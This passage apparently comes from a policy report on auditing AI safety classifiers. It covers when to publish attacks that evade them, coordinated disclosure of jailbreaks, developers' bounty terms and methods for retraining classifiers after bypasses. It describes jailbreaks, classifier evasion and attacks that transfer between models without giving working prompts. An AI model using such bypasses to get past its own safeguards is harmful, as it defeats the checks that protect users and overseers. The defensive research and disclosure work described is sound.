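A content-moderation classifier falls somewhere between the two. If a company runs it centrally, a repaired version can protect every user at once, like a change to a website. If thousands of services have downloaded their own copies, the problem is closer to one that Shevlane and Dafoe describe. In 2003, a computer-security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Even a central repair takes longer than a typical software patch if it requires new training data.

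Attackers can move much faster than that. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. This is good evidence that a developer can't count on a week without attacks after publication. But the figure covers only flaws that many attackers went on to exploit, and some attackers may have known about a flaw beforehand, so it is weak evidence that publication caused the attacks.

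There is better evidence that attacks transfer between models. In EvoHarmBench, about half of the posts rewritten to get past one model also got past another. An auditor who publishes attacks as soon as one company has repaired its classifier may therefore expose other companies' classifiers, which is a strong reason to withhold the attacks from the public. Transfer is a poor reason to keep the weakness itself secret, because it also means that more developers need to know about it.

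### What a gate can enforce

Gated access lets the owner check an applicant's identity and employer, ask what the material is for, and refuse to share it. Once the applicant has a copy, however, the owner can't see what happens to it or take it back.

The risk of a leak grows with each person approved to receive the file. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 39% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200. The owner can make leaks easier to trace by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, but can trace a leak only after the file is public.

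Agreements on how a tool may be used mainly influence people who have something to lose. A university researcher who breaks one could lose a job, while someone who applied under a false name has little to fear. The agreements still tell honest users where the limits are and give the tool's owner grounds for a complaint. But a promise to use the tool only for defence can be hard to interpret, because testing a classifier and preparing to evade it involve the same steps.

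Gated access can also exclude people with a legitimate need for the material. Someone has to decide who is a bona fide researcher, and the easiest thing to check is an applicant's employer. That favours universities and large companies over independent researchers and small platforms, which may have no other source. If one author makes the decision, as with *ADVERSA*, access may also end when that author changes jobs or stops answering emails. An owner could reduce both problems by publishing the criteria and asking an institution to handle requests.

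If auditors withhold the material from everyone, as *DACE* did with its attacker's weights, no recipient can leak it. But this gives less protection than it appears to if readers can build their own version.

### Rebuilding a withheld method

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known test of partial publication. OpenAI announced the language model in February but initially withheld the weights of the larger versions because it worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile.

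The two students who rebuilt the model were capable computer scientists, and most people who wanted to misuse it may not have had the skill to do the same. But once the students published their result, nobody else needed that skill. Withholding a method therefore limits access only until someone rebuilds it and shares it.

Others may also be able to rebuild DACE's attacker without its unreleased weights. The paper describes the whole algorithm and its settings, and the team states that it gives readers enough information to reproduce the main results. The team trained the models on a single machine with eight A100 graphics processors, which many universities and companies could provide. Withholding the weights should stop people who lack that hardware or the skill to use it, and delay others.

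A delay is valuable if the developer uses it to repair the classifier. Suppose that an auditor publishes a method's description, and that anyone without the code must first rebuild it. In simplified form, and never less than zero,

time exposed = repair time + developer's rebuilding time − attackers' rebuilding time

Here is an example in which the repair takes eight weeks, attackers need three weeks to rebuild the method and the developer needs two:

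| Who receives the code | Attacks begin | Repair is ready | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Week 0 | Week 8 | 8 weeks |
| Nobody | Week 3 | Week 10 | 7 weeks |
| The developer only | Week 3 | Week 8 | 5 weeks |

Withholding the code from everyone shortens the exposure by only one week, because it also slows the developer. If the developer needed four weeks to rebuild the method, withholding the code would add a week of exposure, which supports Lent and colleagues' complaint about closed code. Giving the code to the developer alone is best in either case, and reporting the weakness privately before publication could shorten the exposure further. The calculation assumes that a repair works and that only one developer needs it. When a weakness affects several classifiers, each developer without the code has to rebuild the method first.

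### Checking a result that nobody can reproduce

Withholding attacks makes it harder to catch an auditor's mistakes. An auditor might count posts that had lost their harmful meaning as successful attacks, or quietly drop the items that the classifier caught. The NeurIPS guidance in *DACE* says that researchers may have to limit access to some models, but that others should have some way to reproduce or verify the results, such as access to a hosted model.

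To make the results hard to change, an auditor can publish a digital fingerprint of the complete list of test items before the first query. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the items' content, but if the auditor later removes those the classifier caught, the list will no longer match it. This works for a fixed test, but in an adaptive test most of the items don't exist at the start. The auditor can then fingerprint only the starting items and the rules for counting a success, and add the full log at the end.

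An unaltered list can still contain wrong judgements. An independent reviewer could draw a random sample of the claimed successes, read them on the auditor's premises and submit them to the same version of the classifier. If the reviewer confirms all 60 items in a sample, the share of false successes is probably below about 5%, by the 3 / n rule. The reviewer should also sample the claimed failures, because successes wrongly recorded as failures would make the classifier look too strong.

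Testing a generator this way confirms its past results but not its ability to produce new ones. To test that ability, the reviewer can bring 50 new items, have the auditor run the generator on them, and count how many get past the classifier. Suppose the auditor claims a success rate of 80%, and 40% of such items would get through without rewriting. The reviewer would expect about 40 successes if the claim is true and about 20 if the generator adds nothing. With a dividing line at 30, chance would lead to the wrong conclusion less than 1% of the time in either case. The reviewer never needs to see the generator's code, but the rewritten posts should stay on the auditor's machine because they would reveal something about how the generator works.

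All this depends on finding a reviewer whom both sides trust. The developer can check a finding most easily because it has the classifier, but it also has a reason to dispute the finding. Its confirmation of a weakness is strong evidence, because a company gains little by admitting to a fault that doesn't exist, but its silence is much harder to interpret.

Once every affected developer has repaired its classifier and the old attacks no longer work, the auditor can release the attacks it withheld so that other researchers can check the original result. They will need the old version of the classifier, so they can't do this if the developer replaced it without keeping a copy.

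## Reporting weaknesses to developers

An auditor who withholds successful attacks until the developer has repaired the classifier is following coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security. The researcher reports a weakness privately and delays publication for an agreed time so that the developer can fix it. Software companies accepted this practice only after long arguments with researchers, and few AI companies have extended it to content that gets past a classifier.

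### How the process works for software

1. Report. The researcher tells the developer privately how to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers conventional flaws in the company's websites and applications, asks for one flaw per report, the steps that trigger it, its possible impact and any plans to publish.
2. Confirmation. The developer acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and decides how serious it is. Anthropic promises an acknowledgement within three business days.
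3. Repair. The developer writes a patch and distributes it to users.
4. Embargo. From the first report until an agreed date, the researcher tells only the affected parties. In software security this traditionally lasted a few months, according to two researchers who work on AI safety, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.
5. Publication. The developer or the researcher publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and tells users how to protect themselves. It usually credits the person who found it.

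If the researcher's silence has no end date, a developer could prolong it by never finishing the repair. Anthropic aims to publish details of flaws it finds in other organisations' software after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out. The security company NCC Group's *Global Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2025) also allows faster disclosure in exceptional circumstances. A flaw that criminals are already using is an obvious candidate, because silence then mainly keeps the victims uninformed.

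Many products share the same components, so a flaw in one component may affect dozens of vendors that the researcher has never heard of. A coordinator can then take over. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated reports since 1988. It works out who is affected, passes the report on, negotiates a common publication date and issues an advisory. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, it can also give the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same problem.

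A common publication date protects slower vendors, because attackers can use the first advisory to look for the same weakness in other products. However, if each of five vendors has an 80% chance of finishing its repair within 90 days, independently of the others, there is only a 33% chance that all five will finish in time. When some don't, the coordinator must either publish while they are still exposed or wait, possibly indefinitely, for them to finish.

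### Where a classifier weakness differs

A programmer can usually find the cause of a software bug in the code. A classifier learns its behaviour from data, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that weaknesses in such systems are often harder to pinpoint, though they can be easy to exploit.

One missed post is poor evidence of a weakness, because every classifier misses some. A useful report has to show that the classifier misses one type of content more often than it should. For example, it might miss 30% of hateful posts with unfamiliar wording but 10% of other hateful posts. The developer also needs to know the number of items tested, the model version and the threshold. A reporting form designed for software has no obvious place for most of this information.

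A retrained classifier may catch the reported posts and still miss similar ones, so the red team and the developer should agree before the repair starts on what counts as fixed, preferably as a miss rate on items the developer hasn't seen. Otherwise, an embargo that lasts "until the weakness is fixed" might never end.

Classifiers from different companies can also share a weakness without sharing any code, as happened with EvoHarmBench's rewritten posts. A coordinator can't use a list of components to find out which companies are affected, so somebody has to test each classifier or ask its developer to do so.

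Judging severity is the least familiar problem for a software team. Almost any company would want to fix a bug that exposes customers' passwords, but an insult that a classifier misses may be serious in a children's game, trivial on a political forum and no violation at all on a site that permits insults. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines an AI flaw as something that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy. Two companies can therefore both be right when they assign different severity grades to the same report about the same classifier.

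### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked up the reporting policies of 264 companies on the AI product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm. They found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Among companies that build general-purpose models, 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI, while 68% of data-science platform providers had no channel.

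The researchers sorted the companies into 46 that clarified their position on AI flaws, 115 that were silent and 103 that were "restrictive". The "restrictive" label is harsher than the evidence supports, because the team found no reporting channel for 96 of the 103, and only seven explicitly refused reports about AI. Silence doesn't always mean refusal either. The coding company Cursor had patched AI flaws that its policy never mentioned, and 49 of the silent companies took reports through bounty platforms whose forms included AI categories.

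Piao and colleagues counted how often policies accepted each type of AI flaw they named. In the table, model extraction means copying a model by querying it, and prompt injection means inserting instructions into the material a model reads.

| | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
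| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are based on small numbers, but the order makes sense. Companies readily accepted reports of flaws that threatened their own data and intellectual property, but were much less willing to accept reports of what their products might say or help someone do. Reports of a guard classifier's misses belong mostly to the second group.

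Policies excluded such failures partly on practical grounds, describing them as hard to reproduce, lacking any measurable effect on security, or expected behaviour for a language model. OpenAI argued that they were "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them might be infeasible. The point about sessions is reasonable if the concern is one customer breaking into another's account, but it makes little sense for content moderation, which exists largely to protect people other than the user. Someone who gets weapon instructions from a chatbot in a private session can still use them outside it.

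Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving these vendors. Toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47% of the incidents, but few companies treated either as a reportable flaw. The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the incident database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a quiet theft of data.

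The study covers policies up to August 2025, and several companies have since changed theirs. It also sampled companies that sell AI products, so it doesn't show how many social platforms would accept a report about their moderation filters.

### Advice from two UK agencies

AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, considers how far software practice can help with AI safeguards. The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* already gave general advice to organisations that want to receive vulnerability reports. The new guidance adapts that approach to "safeguard bypasses". It applies to guard classifiers because the agencies list "auxiliary classifiers" among the safeguards they have in mind, in a passage quoted in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026).

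The guidance distinguishes bounty programmes, which pay for bypasses, from disclosure programmes, which only receive reports. The agencies broadly welcome both and expect them to help keep safeguards effective after launch, encourage responsible reporting and give researchers a place to practise. But they want developers to have mature security management first. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that this is because a company without it might not handle the bypasses properly.

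Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the main principles. A programme should define its scope clearly so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting anyone else. Otherwise, it will spend the first months processing reports of problems it already knew about. Reports should also be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique identifiers.

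The agencies warn that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They leave some of the hardest questions open, including how public a programme should be, how to handle attacks that transfer between companies, and how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model is in use. The guidance therefore helps developers set up a way to receive reports, but offers little help with resolving disagreements with the people who submit them.

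### The argument over confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave set out that disagreement in August 2026. Both have a stake in it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and publishes the leaderboard of jailbreak costs. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, has tried to report jailbreaks himself. They complain that many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak, that existing bounties impose indefinite confidentiality agreements, and that developers grade reports by criteria nobody else can see.

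Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or details of the classifiers. Anthropic sets payments at its sole discretion, using an internal grading rubric. It may also use, share or publish everything participants submit, indefinitely, including findings that participants may not disclose themselves.

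OpenAI's bounty terms are similar, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

Developers have a good reason for some secrecy, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. If a researcher published a jailbreak for biological weapons before the company could respond, someone else might use it to extract dangerous information. In its terms, Anthropic states only that the agreement protects the programme's confidentiality. A jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another company's model. That is a further reason not to tell the public, but the other company needs to know, and the bounty agreements don't clearly let the researcher warn it.

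Anthropic's general disclosure policy is much more generous. In it, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish once both sides have agreed on timing, asks them to report shared flaws to every affected company, and promises never to restrict those reports. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so researchers have clearer rights when they find a flaw in Anthropic's website than when they find one in its classifiers.

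In its disclosure policy, Anthropic gives an email address for jailbreaks and asks for enough detail to reproduce them, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons. However, one version of Anthropic's security bounty policy on HackerOne gives a different address, and neither policy's legal protections clearly cover someone who has been attacking a model. A developer may also not respond to a report. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

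He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain why some reports go unanswered, because a record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. They show that companies worry about liability, but not that any company ignored a report because of it. Outsiders can't tell whether a company ignored a report deliberately or just failed to check its inbox.

### Google's objection and Anthropic's exception

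Google doesn't accept that jailbreaks need a disclosure programme. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the company's position is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the reporting tools inside its products. When the two researchers tried those tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content, but neither option had a place to describe a method that works on many requests. Google also doesn't promise to act on reports.

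Google is probably right that a programme built around quick patches suits jailbreaks badly. A bounty for each fixable bug could attract thousands of variations on one weakness that the company already knows about and can't fully remove. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Even if repairs are as slow as Google says, that is a reason for a longer embargo, but it doesn't explain why the company wouldn't want a description of the method, which would help the people doing the long-term work.

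Anthropic has a much more open arrangement, but only for cyber jailbreaks. It launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and within days the US government suspended access to the model, reportedly over a jailbreak that unlocked some of its hacking abilities. When the model returned, Anthropic announced an unpaid HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies about it.

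Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from the biology bounty to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. The timing supports them, but another possible reason is that a leaked answer about biology does more lasting damage. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a piece of software, the software's maker can patch it, but nobody can patch the human body's vulnerability to a pathogen. That could justify permanent secrecy about the answers and the working prompts. It is a weaker argument for forbidding a researcher to disclose the type of weakness a year after it was fixed.

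### Remedies in use and on paper

Most of the proposed remedies already exist in some partial form.

| | In place by August 2026 | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower agreements | Anthropic's cyber programme, which requires none | Time limits and exceptions in other bounties |
| Public severity scale | Anthropic's draft for cyber jailbreaks | Agreed scales for other harms, with independent appeals |
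| Legal safe harbour | Promises in some companies' policies | Reliable cover for good-faith testing of models |
| Shared clearing house | CERT/CC for software, and an agreement among some AI companies to share information | A body that grades jailbreaks and coordinates repairs |
| FLARE-AI | A public demonstration with a link to CERT/CC | Delivery to every affected developer |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the weakness is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions that let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. Any company could make these changes on its own by rewriting a contract, so they are the easiest remedy to adopt. The parties would still have to agree on what "general terms" means, because some methods are so simple that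 even a general description would reveal them.

The severity scale needs more work. Anthropic's draft, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google (Quartz, 2026), grades cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 overall. Anthropic can raise the grade if the formula seems to understate the danger, but cannot lower it.

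The date of assessment can change the grade. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would score 0.

Secrecy can also lower a jailbreak's grade, because a jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets the lowest score for discoverability. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, since fewer people can use a secret method. But a company can then lower the provisional grade of its own weakness by binding the finder to silence, so the scale would be a poor basis for comparing companies or setting rewards unless the discoverability score is left out.

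Content moderation would need a different scale. Harassment requires no special knowledge, so a method's gain over existing tools indicates little about the harm it causes. The severity of the content, the number of people likely to see it, and the range of posts the method works on would matter more. Each platform could then apply its own policy to the same measurements.

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Anthropic's promise applies only if the company decides that the researcher acted in good faith, and its policy does not cover the testing of models. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called on AI developers to protect independent researchers. They wrote on behalf of 34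 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. But no company can waive the criminal law, so a safe harbour from an image generator's developer would not protect a tester who produced child sexual abuse material.

The most ambitious proposal is the clearing house, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave imagine as an independent organisation that checks who is submitting, grades each jailbreak by a common standard and notifies all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from the companies' contributions and release figures on how long each company took to fix the jailbreak. Those figures would be valuable because only the companies have them now. But the organisation would carry the same risk of a leak as a host that tests many developers' classifiers, and it would depend on money from the companies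 it was supposed to assess.

### One report for several companies

FLARE-AI deals with a smaller part of the problem, getting a report to the right people. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and few gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. They also saw little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might share the weakness, so a researcher who wants to warn all of these developers has to fill in each form separately.

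With FLARE-AI, the researcher fills in one form, in which only six fields are compulsory. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material itself. The system then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests developers, databases and coordinators to send it to. The researcher chooses the recipients or downloads the file.

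One of those routes leads to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle software flaws. CERT/CC staff review the reports and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected vendors. This gives AI researchers access to a coordinator that many in the field had never heard of, though CERT/CC cannot make a company respond.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents a tool for reporting AI flaws. When it was released on 1 July 2026, the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. The team had consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws, but it had not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. The team says the tool is meant for general-purpose AI systems, which would include a guard classifier in a chatbot but may not include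 a social platform's own hate-speech filter.

Sending one report to many recipients also gives more people access to any sensitive details in it. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so attackers have no central archive to target, but every recipient gets a copy. An auditor with a file of posts that evade several classifiers could use the form to send each developer the type of weakness, the miss rates and an offer of more detail. The auditor could withhold the posts until a developer confirms that its classifier is affected and names the person who will receive them.

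## How audit findings change classifiers

A developer who has confirmed a weakness and received the failing posts still has to turn them into a better classifier.

### From failing posts to a type of error

The invented forum's classifier missed 84 of 400 hateful posts in Polish, or 21%, which is above the 15% limit. Its developer would first rerun the 84 posts through the same version at the same threshold to check whether the misses recur.

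Wrong labels in the training data can cause misses. To find wrong labels, Markov and colleagues split their training data in two, trained a model on each half and had it score the other half. They flagged every item on which the model and the label disagreed, and checked a random sample of the flagged items. If more than 30% of the labels they checked were wrong, they had all the flagged items relabelled.

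The developer then looks for what the misses have in common. Suppose 60 of the 84 missed posts are among the 200 written for the test and 24 are among the 200 older ones. The miss rates are 30% and 12%, which suggests that the classifier is worse at detecting violations in current wording. To check, the developer can rewrite some of the 60 newer posts in older wording and change nothing else. If the classifier now catches them, the wording was probably the cause.

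Suppose the developer retrains the classifier on these 84 posts and other recent Polish ones. It then catches 80 of the 84, but misses 52 of 400 new posts by writers whose work was not in the training data. The forum should judge the repair by this 13% miss rate, which is only just within its limit.

The developer also has to rerun the English posts and the permitted ones, because retraining can unintentionally damage other abilities. The 69,000 template examples improved Markov and colleagues' model on hateful content, but its precision-recall score for graphic violence fell at the same time, from 0.165 to 0.093. Adding 60,000 labelled samples from real traffic raised the graphic violence score to 0.443 and the hateful content score from 0.551 to 0.843.

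To catch such damage, developers keep a regression test, a fixed set of old cases that they run before every release. It should include posts the classifier once missed and posts it wrongly flagged. If developers add an item to the training data, they have to remove it from the test.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Time needed | What the developer needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed threshold | Minutes | Error rates at several thresholds | Reduces one kind of error by increasing the other |
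| Updated reference library | Minutes to hours | Labelled examples | May be better at blocking more than at blocking less |
| New training data | Hours to weeks | Examples, or a description precise enough to write them | Can damage other abilities |
| Added layer or human review | Varies | A way to pick out the doubtful content | Adds cost and delay |
| Clearer policy | Varies | Cases on which labellers disagree | Old labels may need redoing |

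A new threshold applies to a whole category, so if the forum lowered its threshold to catch hateful posts that use current wording, it would also flag more harmless posts of every other kind.

Human review is useful when the developer can locate a weakness but can't yet fix it, which is why the forum sent Polish posts with scores between 0.4 and 0.7 to moderators. A hateful post that scored 0.05 would not reach them. An added layer can catch such posts if it uses information that the original classifier lacks, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does by reading an answer together with the request.

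These remedies won't help much if the policy is unclear, because labellers without precise instructions fall back on their own judgement and the classifier learns from inconsistent answers. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions on cases where labellers and auditors disagreed, then added definitions and examples to the instructions.

### Four rounds of hard examples

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of repeatedly attacking and repairing a classifier. They trained a hate-speech model on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. Trained annotators then wrote texts to fool it and saw its verdicts as they worked. The researchers retrained the model on these texts and had the annotators attack the new version, for four rounds in all.

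From the second round on, half of the entries were altered copies of other entries. An annotator changed just enough to turn a hateful text into an acceptable one, or the reverse, so the model couldn't rely on the words the two texts shared. The finished dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

The table shows how often each version was wrong about the entries in its round, and how it scored on test items set aside from the first and last rounds. The scores are based on F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

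F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers averaged the F1 for hateful and acceptable texts and expressed it out of 100.

| Version | Wrong on its own round | Score on first-round test | Score on last-round test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 44.8 | 60.9 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 90.2 | 60.9 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 91.4 | 74.8 |
| 4 | 27.7% | 92.0 | 76.0 |

The first repair doubled the classifier's score on the kind of text annotators had just written but did not change its score on the last-round test. The next version, trained on the second round's entries, scored much higher on that test. A model trained on those entries alone, about 8,000 of them, scored 74.9, compared with 60.9 for the model trained on almost half a million public entries. The altered copies may explain part of the difference, but the researchers had also given annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit,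 so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Accuracy on HateCheck, the suite of functional tests, rose from 60% for the first version of the classifier to 95% for the fourth. But the second version did worse than the first on acceptable sentences, getting only 67% of them right. HateCheck wasn't a fully independent test, because the list of weaknesses overlapped with the abilities it checks, and 21 of its sentences matched entries in the new dataset when the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation.

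Retraining may still have been working even though the error rate barely changed between the last two rounds, because the annotators had become more skilled. Their entries had also become harder for people to judge. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth. When agreement is that low, a clearer policy might help more than another thousand examples.

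Later work supports training on hard examples but shows that the choice of examples matters. In EvoHarmBench, fine-tuning small models on ordinary posts gave little protection against an adaptive attacker. Markov and colleagues trained on examples from HateCheck and found that their model could flag the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful on its own. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful. Sentences written to diagnose a fault can therefore create a new one if the developer adds them to the training data without balancing them.

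### Sangfor's production classifier

Vidgen and colleagues' annotators worked on a research model, whereas Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, repairs a guard classifier that its customers are using. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six new versions of the classifier made after March 2026, each with added training on a threat that the company had found in live traffic between April and June.

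Sangfor's staff first confirm the threat, which takes about two hours and makes it harder for attackers to poison the training data with false reports. They then describe it and attach at least 30 examples. Language models expand these into about 4,000 training items, half of them harmful and half acceptable. The system keeps every item that the deployed classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easier ones, and trains a new model on everything it has kept so far.

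The new version goes into use if it reaches an F1 of 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. A round took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand.

The table gives the F1 for harmful content on each threat, in the order in which Sangfor dealt with them.

| Threat | Before its repair | After its repair | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
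| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The later repairs did little damage to the earlier ones. The combined scores don't show how much the original faults differed between threats. On gambling, the original classifier missed 57% of harmful items and flagged 18% of acceptable ones. On role-play, it missed only 3% of harmful items but flagged 67% of acceptable ones. After each repair, both error rates on the threat it targeted were below 3%. If the report had mentioned only misses, Sangfor would have overlooked the main problem with role-play.

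Sangfor's developers measured their own product on tests they had built, and no outsider has confirmed the results. The test for dangerous safety advice has only 184 items, so a score of 99.2 means two errors. It includes 56 acceptable items, and by the 3 / n rule, the false-positive rate could still be about 5% even if the product classified all of them correctly.

Ming and colleagues also tested the classifier on attacks that they had reproduced from three published methods. These sets contain only harmful items, so false positives are impossible, precision is always 100%, and

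recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

with F1 written as a fraction. For the set based on mathematical and logical notation, the final F1 of 92.4 corresponds to a recall of 86%. The classifier still missed 14% of those attacks, down from 44% for the original version. That is a real improvement on items outside Sangfor's traffic, but the F1 makes it look more complete than it is.

The rule for releasing a new version also lets small losses add up, because it compares each version only with the one before. On the reproduced attacks in classical Chinese, the miss rate rose from about 5% in the third version to 11% in the sixth, although every version passed. The rule also ignores general tests. The version repaired for gambling lost 4 points on one of six public benchmarks, though the final version scored about the same as the original on that benchmark and higher on the other five.

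The study gives no false-positive rate for ordinary customer traffic. The F1 score on XSTest, a public benchmark that checks for excessive caution about harmless requests, rose from 79.7 to 82.7. This is mildly reassuring, but F1 combines misses and false positives, so a customer couldn't use it to predict how many legitimate requests the new version would block.

The automated process closed 14 of the 15 threats Sangfor faced in those two months. The remaining one was an attack in a language with little training text. The language models couldn't write good enough examples in it, and the staff took over after two failed rounds.

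### Repairs from a few examples

Even 16 hours is a long time if people are already exploiting a weakness. Class-RAG, a design from Meta, avoids retraining by giving the classifier a library of labelled examples to consult. For each new text, the system finds the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, and the classifier receives them along with the text. A developer can change the classifier's behaviour by adding examples to the library, and the change takes effect within minutes to hours, according to *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024).

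The classifier performed poorly on one collection of prompts for image generators, with a precision-recall score of 0.229 using the original library. Adding 1,691 examples from this and another collection raised the score to 0.791. On altered versions of the prompts, such as ones with typing errors, the average rose from 0.235 to 0.677, and adding only 212 examples raised it to 0.501.

The test was easier than a real emergency because the added examples came from the same collections as the test items. In the first collection, most of the harmless items were captions of ordinary photographs, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell captions from prompts.

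Chen and colleagues then reversed every label in the library to see whether the classifier would follow the new labels. It switched 99.5% of the safe items to unsafe, but only 12.3% of the unsafe items to safe. The researchers attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying language model. A developer could therefore use the library to block a new kind of content quickly, but might find it much harder to correct overblocking caused by the new examples.

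A repair may need even fewer examples if a language model can write variations on them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave the developer's side one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each type, and the researchers compared five ways of using them. Fine-tuning a guard classifier worked best. It cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and of unseen modified versions by a factor of more than 15.

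The generated variations mattered more than the choice of language model that wrote them. After fine-tuning without the variations, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% after fine-tuning with all of them. Filters that searched for fixed text patterns also stopped most attacks of the original types, but did considerably worse on the modified ones.

Peng and colleagues set the repaired guard's threshold so that the guard would refuse about as many ordinary requests as it did before the repair. This makes the comparison fairer, but the ordinary requests came from a collection already filtered for inappropriate content, so the result doesn't show how the repaired guard would treat, for example, a nurse's question about overdoses.

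The researchers also wrote the modified attacks in advance, so nobody tried to get past the repaired guard by learning from its answers. A quick repair depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Relying on quick repairs may be good enough for spam, where one missed message does little damage, but it is a poor main defence when a single answer could help someone make a weapon.

### The cost of catching more

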